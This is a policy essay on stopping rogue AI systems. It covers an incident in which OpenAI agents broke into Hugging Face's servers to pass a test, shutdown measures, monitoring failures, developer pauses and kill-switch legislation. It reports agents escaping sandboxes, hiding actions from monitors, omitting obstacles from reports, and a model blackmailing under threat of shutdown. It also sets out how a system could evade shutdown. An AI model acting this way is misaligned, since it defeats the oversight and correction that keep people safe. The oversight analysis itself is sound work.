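One reading of this evidence is that the test was to blame. Models had tried 198 of its 898 tasks many times without ever solving one, and those tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had given the agents plenty of time, a shared server and few safeguards. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped to write its account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". When OpenAI later tested models with the standing instructions and software that it uses in its products, their tendency to compromise computers outside the task could fall by a factor of more than 100.

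On the other reading, training had given the model a dangerous disposition. OpenAI found that agents had sometimes earned rewards for going outside their tasks, and that this behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model. The first signs appeared in ordinary work, such as filling in a spreadsheet, rather than in a hacking test. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI considered the incident a failure of alignment (the model's aims and conduct) as much as a failure of security.

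Other companies have had similar trouble. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 cases in which leading companies' agents did things their users did not want, escaped from a test environment or fabricated results. Nobody can calculate a rate from these cases without knowing how many runs went well, but they make it less likely that a fault peculiar to one test explains the trouble.

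Both readings are probably partly right. The impossible tasks were a mistake, but agents will also meet impossible tasks in ordinary work. A hundredfold reduction may not be enough if companies run agents often. Suppose agents attack outside computers in 5% of difficult runs without the product's instructions and in 0.05% with them. At a company, 100,000 difficult runs with the instructions would still produce about 50 attacks.

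How strongly the incident suggests that the model is dangerous depends on what "dangerous" means. The incident leaves little doubt that this model, in these conditions, will break into other computers when it cannot pass a test honestly. It is much weaker evidence that the model has lasting aims for which it would harm people or resist being shut down. If 80% of systems with such aims would have behaved this way in the test, and 40% of systems without them, the incident would raise a 10% probability that the model has such aims to only about 18%. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed that the investigation would not cover the question of more harmful behaviour.

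Both readings supported stopping the test, cutting network access and locking away the weights, all of which OpenAI could reverse, but neither gave it a strong reason to delete the model permanently. If the test was to blame, the next model to take it might do the same. If training was to blame, models derived from this one or trained by the same methods might share the disposition. Deletion would also destroy evidence, as venting a tank does. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and study their training data, which requires keeping both the models and the data.

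The speed of the attack is a reason to take a reversible step without waiting for an explanation. Agents needed less than 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's servers, and investigators were still discussing their motives weeks later. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The rule is much like the countdown for a rocket that has stopped sending data.

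OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but the company made the estimate after learning what to look for, and the agents in this incident wrote openly about what they were doing. A model that reveals less in its reasoning, as Astra can, might trigger an alert later or not at all.

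## Ways to stop an AI system, and what each one leaves recoverable

An alert is useful only if someone can then stop the system. A large AI model may have no single off switch, because it runs on many computers, often in several buildings. One company may own the model, another the buildings, and others the network cables and power lines.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), arranges the ways of stopping an AI system in a ladder of six steps. It names who would take each step in the United States and explains how the step could fail. The table adds two columns to this ladder, one for the harm each step would do and one for what people could restore afterwards.

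| Step | Who acts | How it can fail | Collateral harm | What people can restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitor the system | Developer or deployer | The system conceals its activity, or nobody watches closely enough | Computing costs, tasks interrupted by mistake | Nearly everything |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The agent has credentials nobody knows about | Other software with the same credentials stops working | Access, with new credentials |
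| 3. Stop the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control | Every customer loses the model | The model, if someone has kept the weights |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised | All other work in the building stops | Stored data and services, but not unsaved work |
| 5. Force a cut in its network connections | Companies that carry its traffic | They miss a connection | Everyone in the building goes offline | The connections, with the machines still running |
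| 6. Cut its grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad | Everything in the building stops if the cut works, and the grid may become unstable | Power and services, but not unsaved work |

### Monitoring and credentials

Monitoring may not stop anything by itself, but without it people may not know that they need to take the other steps. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's monitoring system tried ten times to detect each of 40 simulated attacks. It missed 20 of them every time and caught only 8 every time. Anthropic says the system caught 50% of malicious behaviour, a figure that seems to count any attack detected at least once in ten attempts. Based on these results, the average detection rate on a single attempt was only 23–47%.

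Agents may also find ways around the monitors. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several new weaknesses, not all of which Anthropic has fixed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research also reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

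According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Monitors also make mistakes, and OpenAI warns in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its safeguards may interrupt legitimate work. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and let the task continue, so a false alarm may delay the work by only a few minutes, but if a business has connected its own software to the model, the task stops.

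Revoking credentials can be just as narrow. MuleSoft, part of Salesforce, sells Agent Kill Switch, which can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but that can be true only of credentials the product controls. An agent that has copied another company's password, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face incident, can use it until that company changes it.

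### Stopping the model

In November 2026, OpenAI described a system called Control Room, which can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. It works on the servers that run the models, so it does not depend on each research project having its own off switch.

Deciding to stop an AI system takes much longer than stopping it. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up suspicious activity, and its rule for severe alerts then allows them another 30 minutes. The stop itself could account for about 1% of the delay. A faster switch would save almost no time, but the fully automatic shutdown OpenAI wants for severe problems could remove the second 30 minutes.

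Stopping the model may not stop the agent. An agent also has a *harness*, the software that gives the model instructions, memory and tools. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor, told USA Today that a harness may be only 20 to 30 lines of code and can switch to another company's model if it loses its connection to the first. The replacement model would have the same instructions, notes and passwords.

Nguyen argues that a model without a harness cannot be rogue, by definition, so people have to shut down the harness. But the model matters too, because in the Hugging Face incident, training seems to have made the main model more likely to go outside its task, and another model in the same harness might have refused. People who find a dangerous agent should try to stop both the model and the harness, and ask other AI companies to block the harness.

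A developer also cannot switch off copies on other people's machines. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run a copy are smaller, more numerous and harder to find than the sites that could train one. Colgan and colleagues accept that pulling the plug is unlikely to work on a system that can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can find it and order a shutdown.

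They give an invented example of a less extreme case. A mid-sized firm licenses a developer's model, trains it further for hacking work and runs it on rented machines in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent gets into the systems of a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates new credentials for itself, extracts money disguised as consulting fees and sends the firm false logs. The developer controls neither the modified model nor the machines, and the firm does not know that anything is wrong. But the machines are in a known building, which someone could still shut down or cut off.

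### Buildings, cables and power

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, considers it technically trivial to switch off an AI system locally, such as in a single building, because someone can just unplug a cable (Hall, 2026, *What even is an AI kill switch?*). He thinks local measures could have been enough for the incidents seen so far, but that doing the same worldwide would be almost impossible.

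Unplugging the machines also stops everyone else's work in the building. Customers can restart their services from stored data, but they lose anything unsaved. Investigators lose whatever was in the computers' working memory, which may hold the best evidence of what the agents were doing.

Cutting only the network connections preserves the evidence in the machines' memory, because the machines stay on. But the system also keeps running, and it may be able to alter logs or damage files inside the building. If the operator does not cooperate, the authorities have to reach every company that connects the building to the outside world. If there are six such companies, and each independently has a 90% chance of cutting its connection within an hour, the chance that all six are cut by then is only 53%.

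Cutting grid power would not by itself stop a large data centre, because batteries take over at once and generators can run for as long as they have fuel. Colgan and colleagues mention two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. To stop the machines, someone would have to enter the building and shut off the backup supply, or keep fuel from reaching the generators and wait for them to run out. But anyone who could get in and had the operator's help could shut down the computers directly. Colgan and colleagues therefore consider a grid cut a weak backstop at best.

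Cutting a data centre's power may also disrupt other people's electricity supply. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability, issued a serious warning about data centres. Roberts (2026) explains in *Why is NERC so worried about data centers?* that they can suddenly stop drawing hundreds of megawatts, and the disturbance can spread into widespread blackouts. The grid loses that demand whether the computers stop or switch to generators, so an abrupt cut could cause a blackout while the AI system kept running. The utility could reduce the danger by warning grid operators and cutting the supply in stages, but that would take longer.

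A single cause can defeat several of the six steps. Colgan and colleagues argue that a capable system could deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, break into the computers that would carry it out, or falsify the monitoring so that nobody sees a problem. Suppose each of the first four steps fails 30% of the time. If the failures are independent, all four fail in less than 1% of cases. If one dangerous system in ten can defeat all four, they fail together about 10% of the time, even though each step still fails only 30% of the time overall.

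### Narrow and broad versions of the same step

The ladder is only a rough guide to how much harm each measure does. Each technical level has narrow and broad measures, according to *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. On the network, a company could block one address or disconnect many. In a data centre, it could disconnect one chip or the whole building. Shutting down a small data centre might therefore do less harm than stopping a model that millions of people use, even though the shutdown comes later on the ladder.

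The right measure also depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that restricting access to the model, blocking an address or disconnecting a chip could stop a malicious customer of a commercial model. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator noticing may require several broader measures at once and more coordination. Before giving an order, officials need to know where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to check that it has worked.

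Officials rarely know what would halt an incident, so they face a choice like the crew's between spraying the tank and venting it. Suppose a dangerous agent would do 1,000 units of harm if nobody stopped it. Blocking its known credentials does 1 unit of harm and stops the agent 60% of the time, while shutting down the building does 60 units and stops it 95% of the time. If officials have time for only one measure and think the agent is 50% likely to be dangerous, they should shut down the building. If they think it is 10% likely, they should block the credentials, because shutting down the building would avert only 35 more units of harm on average while causing 59 more.

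Chips could one day provide a switch that shuts down as few or as many of them as needed. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid licence. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests a similar arrangement in which each chip must receive a message every minute or stop working. An AI system could not keep such a chip running just by blocking a stop order, because the chip would also stop if it received no message.

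If chips shut off when they stop receiving messages, failures in the messaging system become much more harmful. Even if the messages got through 99.99% of the time, the chips would be off for about 53 minutes a year, unless the designers let them run for a while without a message. Hackers who blocked the messages could shut down every service that relied on the chips. The Indian Express (2026) raises the same worry about software kill switches, and adds that redesigning the chips could take years. The new design also wouldn't affect chips already in use.

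### Stopping a model without deleting it

A developer can stop every copy of a model today and restart it from the same weights next month. Deleting the weights is close to irreversible, because retraining could be very expensive and would probably not produce quite the same model.

Nobody can steal or restart deleted weights. Even a careful developer might restart a preserved model by mistake, or overlook a running copy, as OpenAI did in July. But deleting the developer's weights doesn't remove a copy that someone has already stolen.

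Deleting a model's weights destroys evidence. With the weights, investigators can question the model, study its internal calculations and put it back in the situation where it misbehaved. They also need the harness, the instructions, the agents' notes and the logs, because the weights alone do not record what happened in a given run. A company that kept the weights but wiped the servers might be unable to reproduce the incident.

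Developers can't recover deleted weights, so postponing deletion usually has option value. Suppose the weights are worth 20 units as evidence and their theft would do 1,000 units of harm. Deleting them at once is better only if the chance of theft during the investigation exceeds 2%. Developers can lower that chance by encrypting the weights, storing them offline and dividing the key among several people. If theft later seems imminent, they can destroy every copy of the key, which takes only moments and has much the same effect as deleting the files.

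Deletion might also harm the system itself. Nobody knows whether any AI system has interests, but if one does, it may lose more from deletion than from a pause. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released, and of any model it put to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It gave the possible welfare of models as one reason. Preserving weights costs little, so a company can do it as a precaution.

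Anthropic's commitment to preserve model weights keeps it possible to run the models again but does not promise that anyone will. It also does not cover experimental models that Anthropic neither releases nor uses much, although such a model could cause a serious incident and leave the most useful evidence.

Another of Anthropic's reasons for preserving model weights was that models had sometimes misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. The Indian Express describes research in which an Anthropic model used blackmail and deception under threat of shutdown. A believable promise to preserve the weights might weaken that tendency. It would help less with an agent that resists shutdown in order to finish its task, since the task would remain unfinished even if the weights were safe.

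### What developers paused in 2026

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research environments where they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which projects could resume. Further pauses followed at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Pause | Status |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning (training by reward) for its latest models intended for release | Ended after two weeks |
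| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Started again on August 28 |
| OpenAI's training of its most capable models, from September 20 | Ended on October 1, without live internet access |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved, with GPT-6.2 Astra released on November 17 |
| Some of Anthropic's training environments, tests and other training | Unclear |

OpenAI's first pauses were prompted by the incident and by early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might be capable of extremely dangerous hacking. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) calls the slowdown possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over hacking concerns. When OpenAI restarted its largest run, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

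The September pause began after a model in training used a network configuration error to get out of a supposedly offline environment. According to OpenAI's statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company used the pause to have teams of agents search for ways out, and they found previously unknown software flaws, ways to escape from isolated machines and a hidden channel for communicating through the hardware. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some connection to the outside. OpenAI fixed flaws before resuming training and kept live internet access off.

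Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised task or telling users what work it had done. Nearly two months later, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's assessment that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most conduct tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests and was better at evading monitors in some of them. It may still be an improvement on the shelved model, but the delay did not clearly solve the reporting problem.

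In August, Anthropic announced that it had paused some of its riskier training environments. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which summarises reporting by Axios, adds that Anthropic delayed a stage of *pre-training*, the initial training on large amounts of data, to strengthen its security. It also temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access. It is unclear whether all these pauses have ended.

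All these measures were reversible in that the companies could resume, but they could not recover the lost time. OpenAI's two dated pauses in training lasted 25 days in total. The company wrote in August that its new security work had caused "great cost and delays" to research, but gave no figure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) accepts that the company's safety requirements slow releases, and argues that they let it move forward with greater confidence.

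### Stopping early and often

Stopping early can be justified even when a model is probably safe. Suppose that pausing a research model does 2 units of harm, that a dangerous model would do 1,000, and that the pause works 95% of the time. The developer's intervention threshold is then a 0.2% probability that the model is dangerous, compared with the crew's 10.5% threshold for venting the tank. At 0.2%, hundreds of needless pauses for each needed one can be worth the harm they do. Each pause also gives investigators time to learn whether they need to do something more drastic.

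That calculation applies best to research, where a pause mainly delays the developer's own staff. If hospitals, banks and power companies rely on the model, stopping it may do 50 units of harm, and the threshold rises to 5.3%. A contributor to *Un-unpluggability*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, predicts that economic and emotional dependence will eventually make shutting AI systems down unthinkable, even if everyone nominally agreed that the systems had a 1% chance of contributing to human extinction.

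Nobody can test that prediction yet, but dependence makes every later stop more harmful. Developers and their customers can limit the harm by keeping a simpler system or a manual procedure ready. Short planned outages would show which services cannot cope, and hospitals could prepare for outages as they do for power cuts. Frequent practice stops may therefore make an emergency stop less harmful, if they are brief and customers know about them in advance.

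False alarms can also make monitoring less effective. If 300 of every 301 alarms are false, a pause is still justified each time under the 0.2% threshold, but the staff on duty may never see a real one. They may start looking for reasons to dismiss alarms, or researchers may learn to avoid the monitor. If a sensitive alarm catches 90% of dangerous systems but staff act on only half of its warnings, they stop 45% of those systems. With a less sensitive alarm that catches 60%, they would stop 57% if they acted on 95% of its warnings. Automatic pauses don't depend on staff responding, but people whose work keeps stopping will still press to have them switched off.

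The most serious objection is that a stop can warn the system. If the system has a copy elsewhere, that copy may respond by hiding, changing its passwords or acting sooner. Even a pause can therefore have an irreversible effect, because the operator can restart the stopped copy but cannot take back the warning. Escalating one step at a time may give a capable system several warnings.

Searching quietly for copies of the system before stopping it can be better than stopping it at once. Suppose an immediate stop has a 60% chance of reaching every copy, a day's search would raise that to 90%, and stopping only some copies would not prevent the disaster. The investigators should search first unless the disaster has more than a one-third chance of happening that day. If they cannot wait, they should try to cut the known connections, revoke the known credentials and stop the known copies at the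 same time.

Repeated stops could also affect what a model learns. If a developer stops a training run whenever the monitor detects misconduct, and the interrupted attempts earn no reward, the training favours attempts that do not trigger the monitor. Some of these will be free of misconduct, and others will hide it better. The developer should therefore find the cause of the misconduct after a stop, and be wary of resuming the same training just because the alarms have stopped.

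These objections matter less for an agent that runs only on the developer's own machines and has no customers depending on it. Pausing such an agent early usually sacrifices little and protects against greater harm. But companies may still be slow to stop a system that earns money. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that warns of human extinction from AI, argues that companies have repeatedly found reasons to dismiss warning signs instead of taking their models offline. OpenAI's pauses are some evidence against this, since the company gave up weeks of training and a planned release. However, the pauses came after its agents had broken into another company, and they mostly stopped research rather than existing products.

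Vermeer told USA Today that shutting down a data centre exposes a company to liability and angry customers. He said it may never be rational for the people in charge of a kill switch to use it if they are not liable for the damage that results from not using it.

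## Who may order an AI system to be stopped

If the people who control a kill switch have reasons not to use it, a government may want the power to order its use. In June 2026 the US government used export control laws to cut off access to two AI models. Members of Congress have since proposed a power designed for this purpose, but Congress had not created one by the start of December.

### The order on Anthropic's models

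On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse such as hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the US government with instructions to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

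The order was based on *export controls*, which limit foreigners' access to sensitive goods and technology. It allowed Americans to keep using the models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so Anthropic cut off everyone's access to them. Customers could still use its older models.

The letter gave no details of the danger. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), officials had offered only verbal evidence of a *jailbreak*, a way to make a model do what its safeguards should prevent. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company repeated the work with other models, several weaker models found the same flaws and every model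 it tested could write the same code.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, gives a more alarming account, in which the jailbreak reportedly gave access to Mythos 5 and the White House worried that China could use it. Officials may also have had intelligence they could not share.

If Anthropic is right about the other models, Amazon's report was weak evidence. Suppose officials had thought there was a 5% chance that Fable 5's safeguards were dangerously poor. Suppose also that testers could find a bypass this minor in 95% of models with poor safeguards and 80% of models with good ones. The report should then have raised the officials' estimate only to 5.9%.

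A 5.9% chance of disaster could still justify a temporary suspension. If a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm and a suspension would prevent it 95% of the time, the suspension is worthwhile if it does less than about 56 units of harm. But by the same reasoning, officials could have justified a suspension before they saw the report, provided it did up to 47.5 units of harm, and perhaps a suspension of any equally powerful new model. Anthropic objected that if the government applied its standard to the whole industry, new releases would essentially stop.

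Anthropic then trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

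The government can evidently stop a commercial model within hours when it has a usable legal power and the company obeys. Export controls are poorly suited to an AI system that has escaped control, because they restrict who may use a model, while officials would need to stop what the system is doing. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. If companies did check, a similar order would be less disruptive, but it would leave the model running for every American customer.

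### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) would let the US Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of an AI system. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. It would cover AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. It would apply to a company that operates such a system, offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

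Read literally, the revenue test excludes a model in its first year on the market, because the model had no revenue the year before. Fable 5 was three days old when the Commerce Department acted. Homeland Security could close this gap, because the bill requires it to update the definitions every year.

Covered companies would need the technical means to stop a model's output, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down. When writing the detailed rules, the department would have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. It would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

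The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of these events would count:

- sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, or interference with it
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
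- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence but does not need their consent. The ordered action must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

This trigger is too narrow because the Secretary could not act on strong evidence that a first incident was about to happen. It is also too broad, since a coding agent that deleted a failing test instead of fixing the program might count as pursuing an unintended goal. The limits on the power would then depend almost entirely on how officials and courts understood the word "proportionate".

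A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company would also have 60 days to petition a federal appeals court in Washington. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision and no end date for the order.

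Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $20 million is about 15 times its average daily revenue. For one with annual revenue of $50 billion, it is about 15% of average daily revenue, so a large company might rather pay the fine for a few days than stop a profitable model. The department could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court.

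A critic quoted by Computer Weekly calls detection "the real bottleneck" and notes that no US order can reach foreign copies of a model or copies that anyone can download. He adds that stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done, such as gaining a foothold in another network. These are good reasons not to rely on the bill alone, but weaker reasons to reject it, because a company that has detected a problem may still be unwilling to stop its model.

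According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on January 3. Otherwise, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the Democratic majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. President Trump has threatened to veto Democratic legislation, and those majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed to override him, so Republican support would still matter.

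### Incidents that begin in a test

Under the bill, an event is a covered incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". *Red-teaming* means attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. The attack on Hugging Face began during a test, so Broadband Breakfast asks whether the bill would have covered it.

The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. Hugging Face's servers were not part of such an environment, so the department could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents broke out. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could reply that the agents were still trying to pass their test. The evidence about the agents' motives would support this.

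Another reason the bill might not have applied to the attack is that it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and OpenAI had not released the main model involved. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's GPT models also took part. The department might therefore have had authority over only the model responsible for the smaller part of the attack.

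The exclusion has a sensible purpose. Testers often try to provoke sabotage and concealment, and companies would have a reason to test less if they had to report an incident every time the testers succeeded. The bill could instead exclude only events that stay inside the test environment, and include any that affect a computer whose owner has not agreed to take part. It could also cover unreleased models, since a developer's most capable model may be among them.

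These changes would probably have made little difference in July, because OpenAI learned of the attack only after it had ended. The bill would give a company 15 days to report an incident, while the agents spread through Hugging Face's servers in about 13 hours.

### Other American proposals

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require developers to install a kill switch in advanced models and would make them, not the government, responsible for using it. On September 16 he asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that such an open-ended requirement might apply even to software that analyses drug prescriptions. Paul suggested a committee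 to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay.

The cost and revenue limits in H.R. 9917 meet much of Paul's objection. Kennedy's bill has the advantage that developers usually know more than officials about what their systems are doing and what a stop would break. But requiring a company to install a switch does little to overcome its reluctance to use it.

Bill Gates argues for mandatory monitoring instead of a shutdown mechanism. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, quotes him as saying that there are not yet AI systems that "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down". The Hugging Face incident partly supports him, since OpenAI could stop the agents once it knew about them. But they had taken over other people's computers, and a company that learns of this from better monitoring still needs a reliable way to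 stop the agents. Giella also describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, a bipartisan bill that would have a federal agency write standards for tracking AI agents, verifying who built them and revoking their access.

California has come closer than Congress to requiring a kill switch. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required some developers to be able to shut down their models fully, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. On September 18, 2026, he revived the idea in an executive order that gave state officials and outside experts until November 16 to recommend changes to state law. The order does not itself require a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

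The order asks them to consider having an independent organisation check continually that each switch works. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that they will also consider placing independent auditors inside AI companies and adding loss-of-control incidents, such as the Hugging Face attack, to the events companies must report. Continual checks would improve on a simple duty to install a switch, because a switch that worked last year may not reach this year's copies of a model. But the order does not specify who would decide to use a switch.

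Congress could also limit what California does. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan House bill, would stop states from adding audit and incident-reporting duties for AI developers. One of its sponsors is now revising it so that stricter state laws would survive.

### Britain and the European Union

The UK government has rejected an amendment that would have created a shutdown power. Ministers would have to rely on more general laws, such as the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows them to make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage, for instance to health services or electricity supplies, and existing law would be too slow or ineffective. The regulations must be proportionate and lapse after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament has not approved them, although ministers can make new ones.

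Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict the model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". It can first discuss the problem with the provider and accept binding promises instead. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

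Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The wording does not attach the same condition to withdrawing a model, even though withdrawal is more drastic. The power is designed for products on sale, so it would probably not have covered OpenAI's unreleased model. Withdrawing a model from Europe would also not stop copies running elsewhere.

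| Measure | Effect | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US export-control order | Suspended foreigners' access to two models | Lifted on June 30 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security could order a stop | In a House committee in late November |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Developers must have a switch and decide when to use it | Blocked in the Senate on September 16 |
| California's executive order | Experts study a required switch | Deadline for advice passed on November 16, with no switch required by the order |
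| UK amendment | Would have created a shutdown power | Rejected by the government |
| EU AI Act | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Enforceable since August 2 |

### Cutting the power within the law

All these measures depend on a developer that can stop its own system. If it can't, officials may want to cut the electricity. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do this quickly and lawfully. If private firms refuse to act, the realistic route is to have a judge order a data centre to shut down, but that takes time. The legal powers to force network companies to disconnect one are ill-suited to the purpose, untested, or both.

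A disaster could happen while officials wait for a court order. Suppose a dangerous agent has a 2% chance of causing a disaster in each hour that it runs. If officials need two days to obtain and enforce the order, the chance of a disaster before then is 62%, compared with 11% if they need six hours. Officials could save some time by drafting the application in advance and arranging for a judge to be on call, as courts already do for urgent search warrants.

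Colgan and colleagues focus on moderately dangerous systems in known buildings. In an emergency that threatened civilisation, they think officials might disregard the legal obstacles. In a lesser emergency, a utility or data centre would have good reason to ask for a valid order first, because it could face claims from everyone it disconnected.

Critics say current proposals focus on who decides to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. In their invented example, a mid-sized firm modifies a licensed model and loses control of it. H.R. 9917 would probably not cover the firm, because its revenue from the model would be below $500 million. The bill might cover the model's developer, but the developer has no control over the modified copy. The bill would not cover the data centre that houses the machines unless the data centre also sold a covered AI system.

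### Preparing for an order

A year before the Hugging Face attack, the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Governments and companies had no shared way of analysing the risk. Detection depended mainly on the developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking.

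They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. Governments should track large computing resources, consider mandatory incident reports, and protect employees who raise concerns. Developers should write escalation procedures, practise them regularly, and prepare containment measures that are fast and flexible.

Practice exercises may be the best value among these recommendations. They cost little, and they could show officials before an emergency that a company has no way to check nationality, or that nobody knows which networks serve a building. Agreed criteria might also have helped in June, when OpenAI's on-call staff advised against stopping the test after an early alert. The report's summary is less specific about who should have the authority to order a stop, so a country could follow most of its advice and still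 have nobody with a clear right to act.

### Evidence, harm and the length of an order

H.R. 9917 does not specify how sure the Secretary must be that an incident has occurred. The right level of certainty depends on the measure. With the figures above for the disaster and for effectiveness, suspending one account, at a loss of 1 unit, is justified if the Secretary believes there is about a 0.1% chance that an incident has occurred, far below the 5.3% needed to stop a widely used model. Without including such figures, a law could allow officials to suspend an account on reasonable suspicion and require stronger evidence, in writing, before they stop a whole model.

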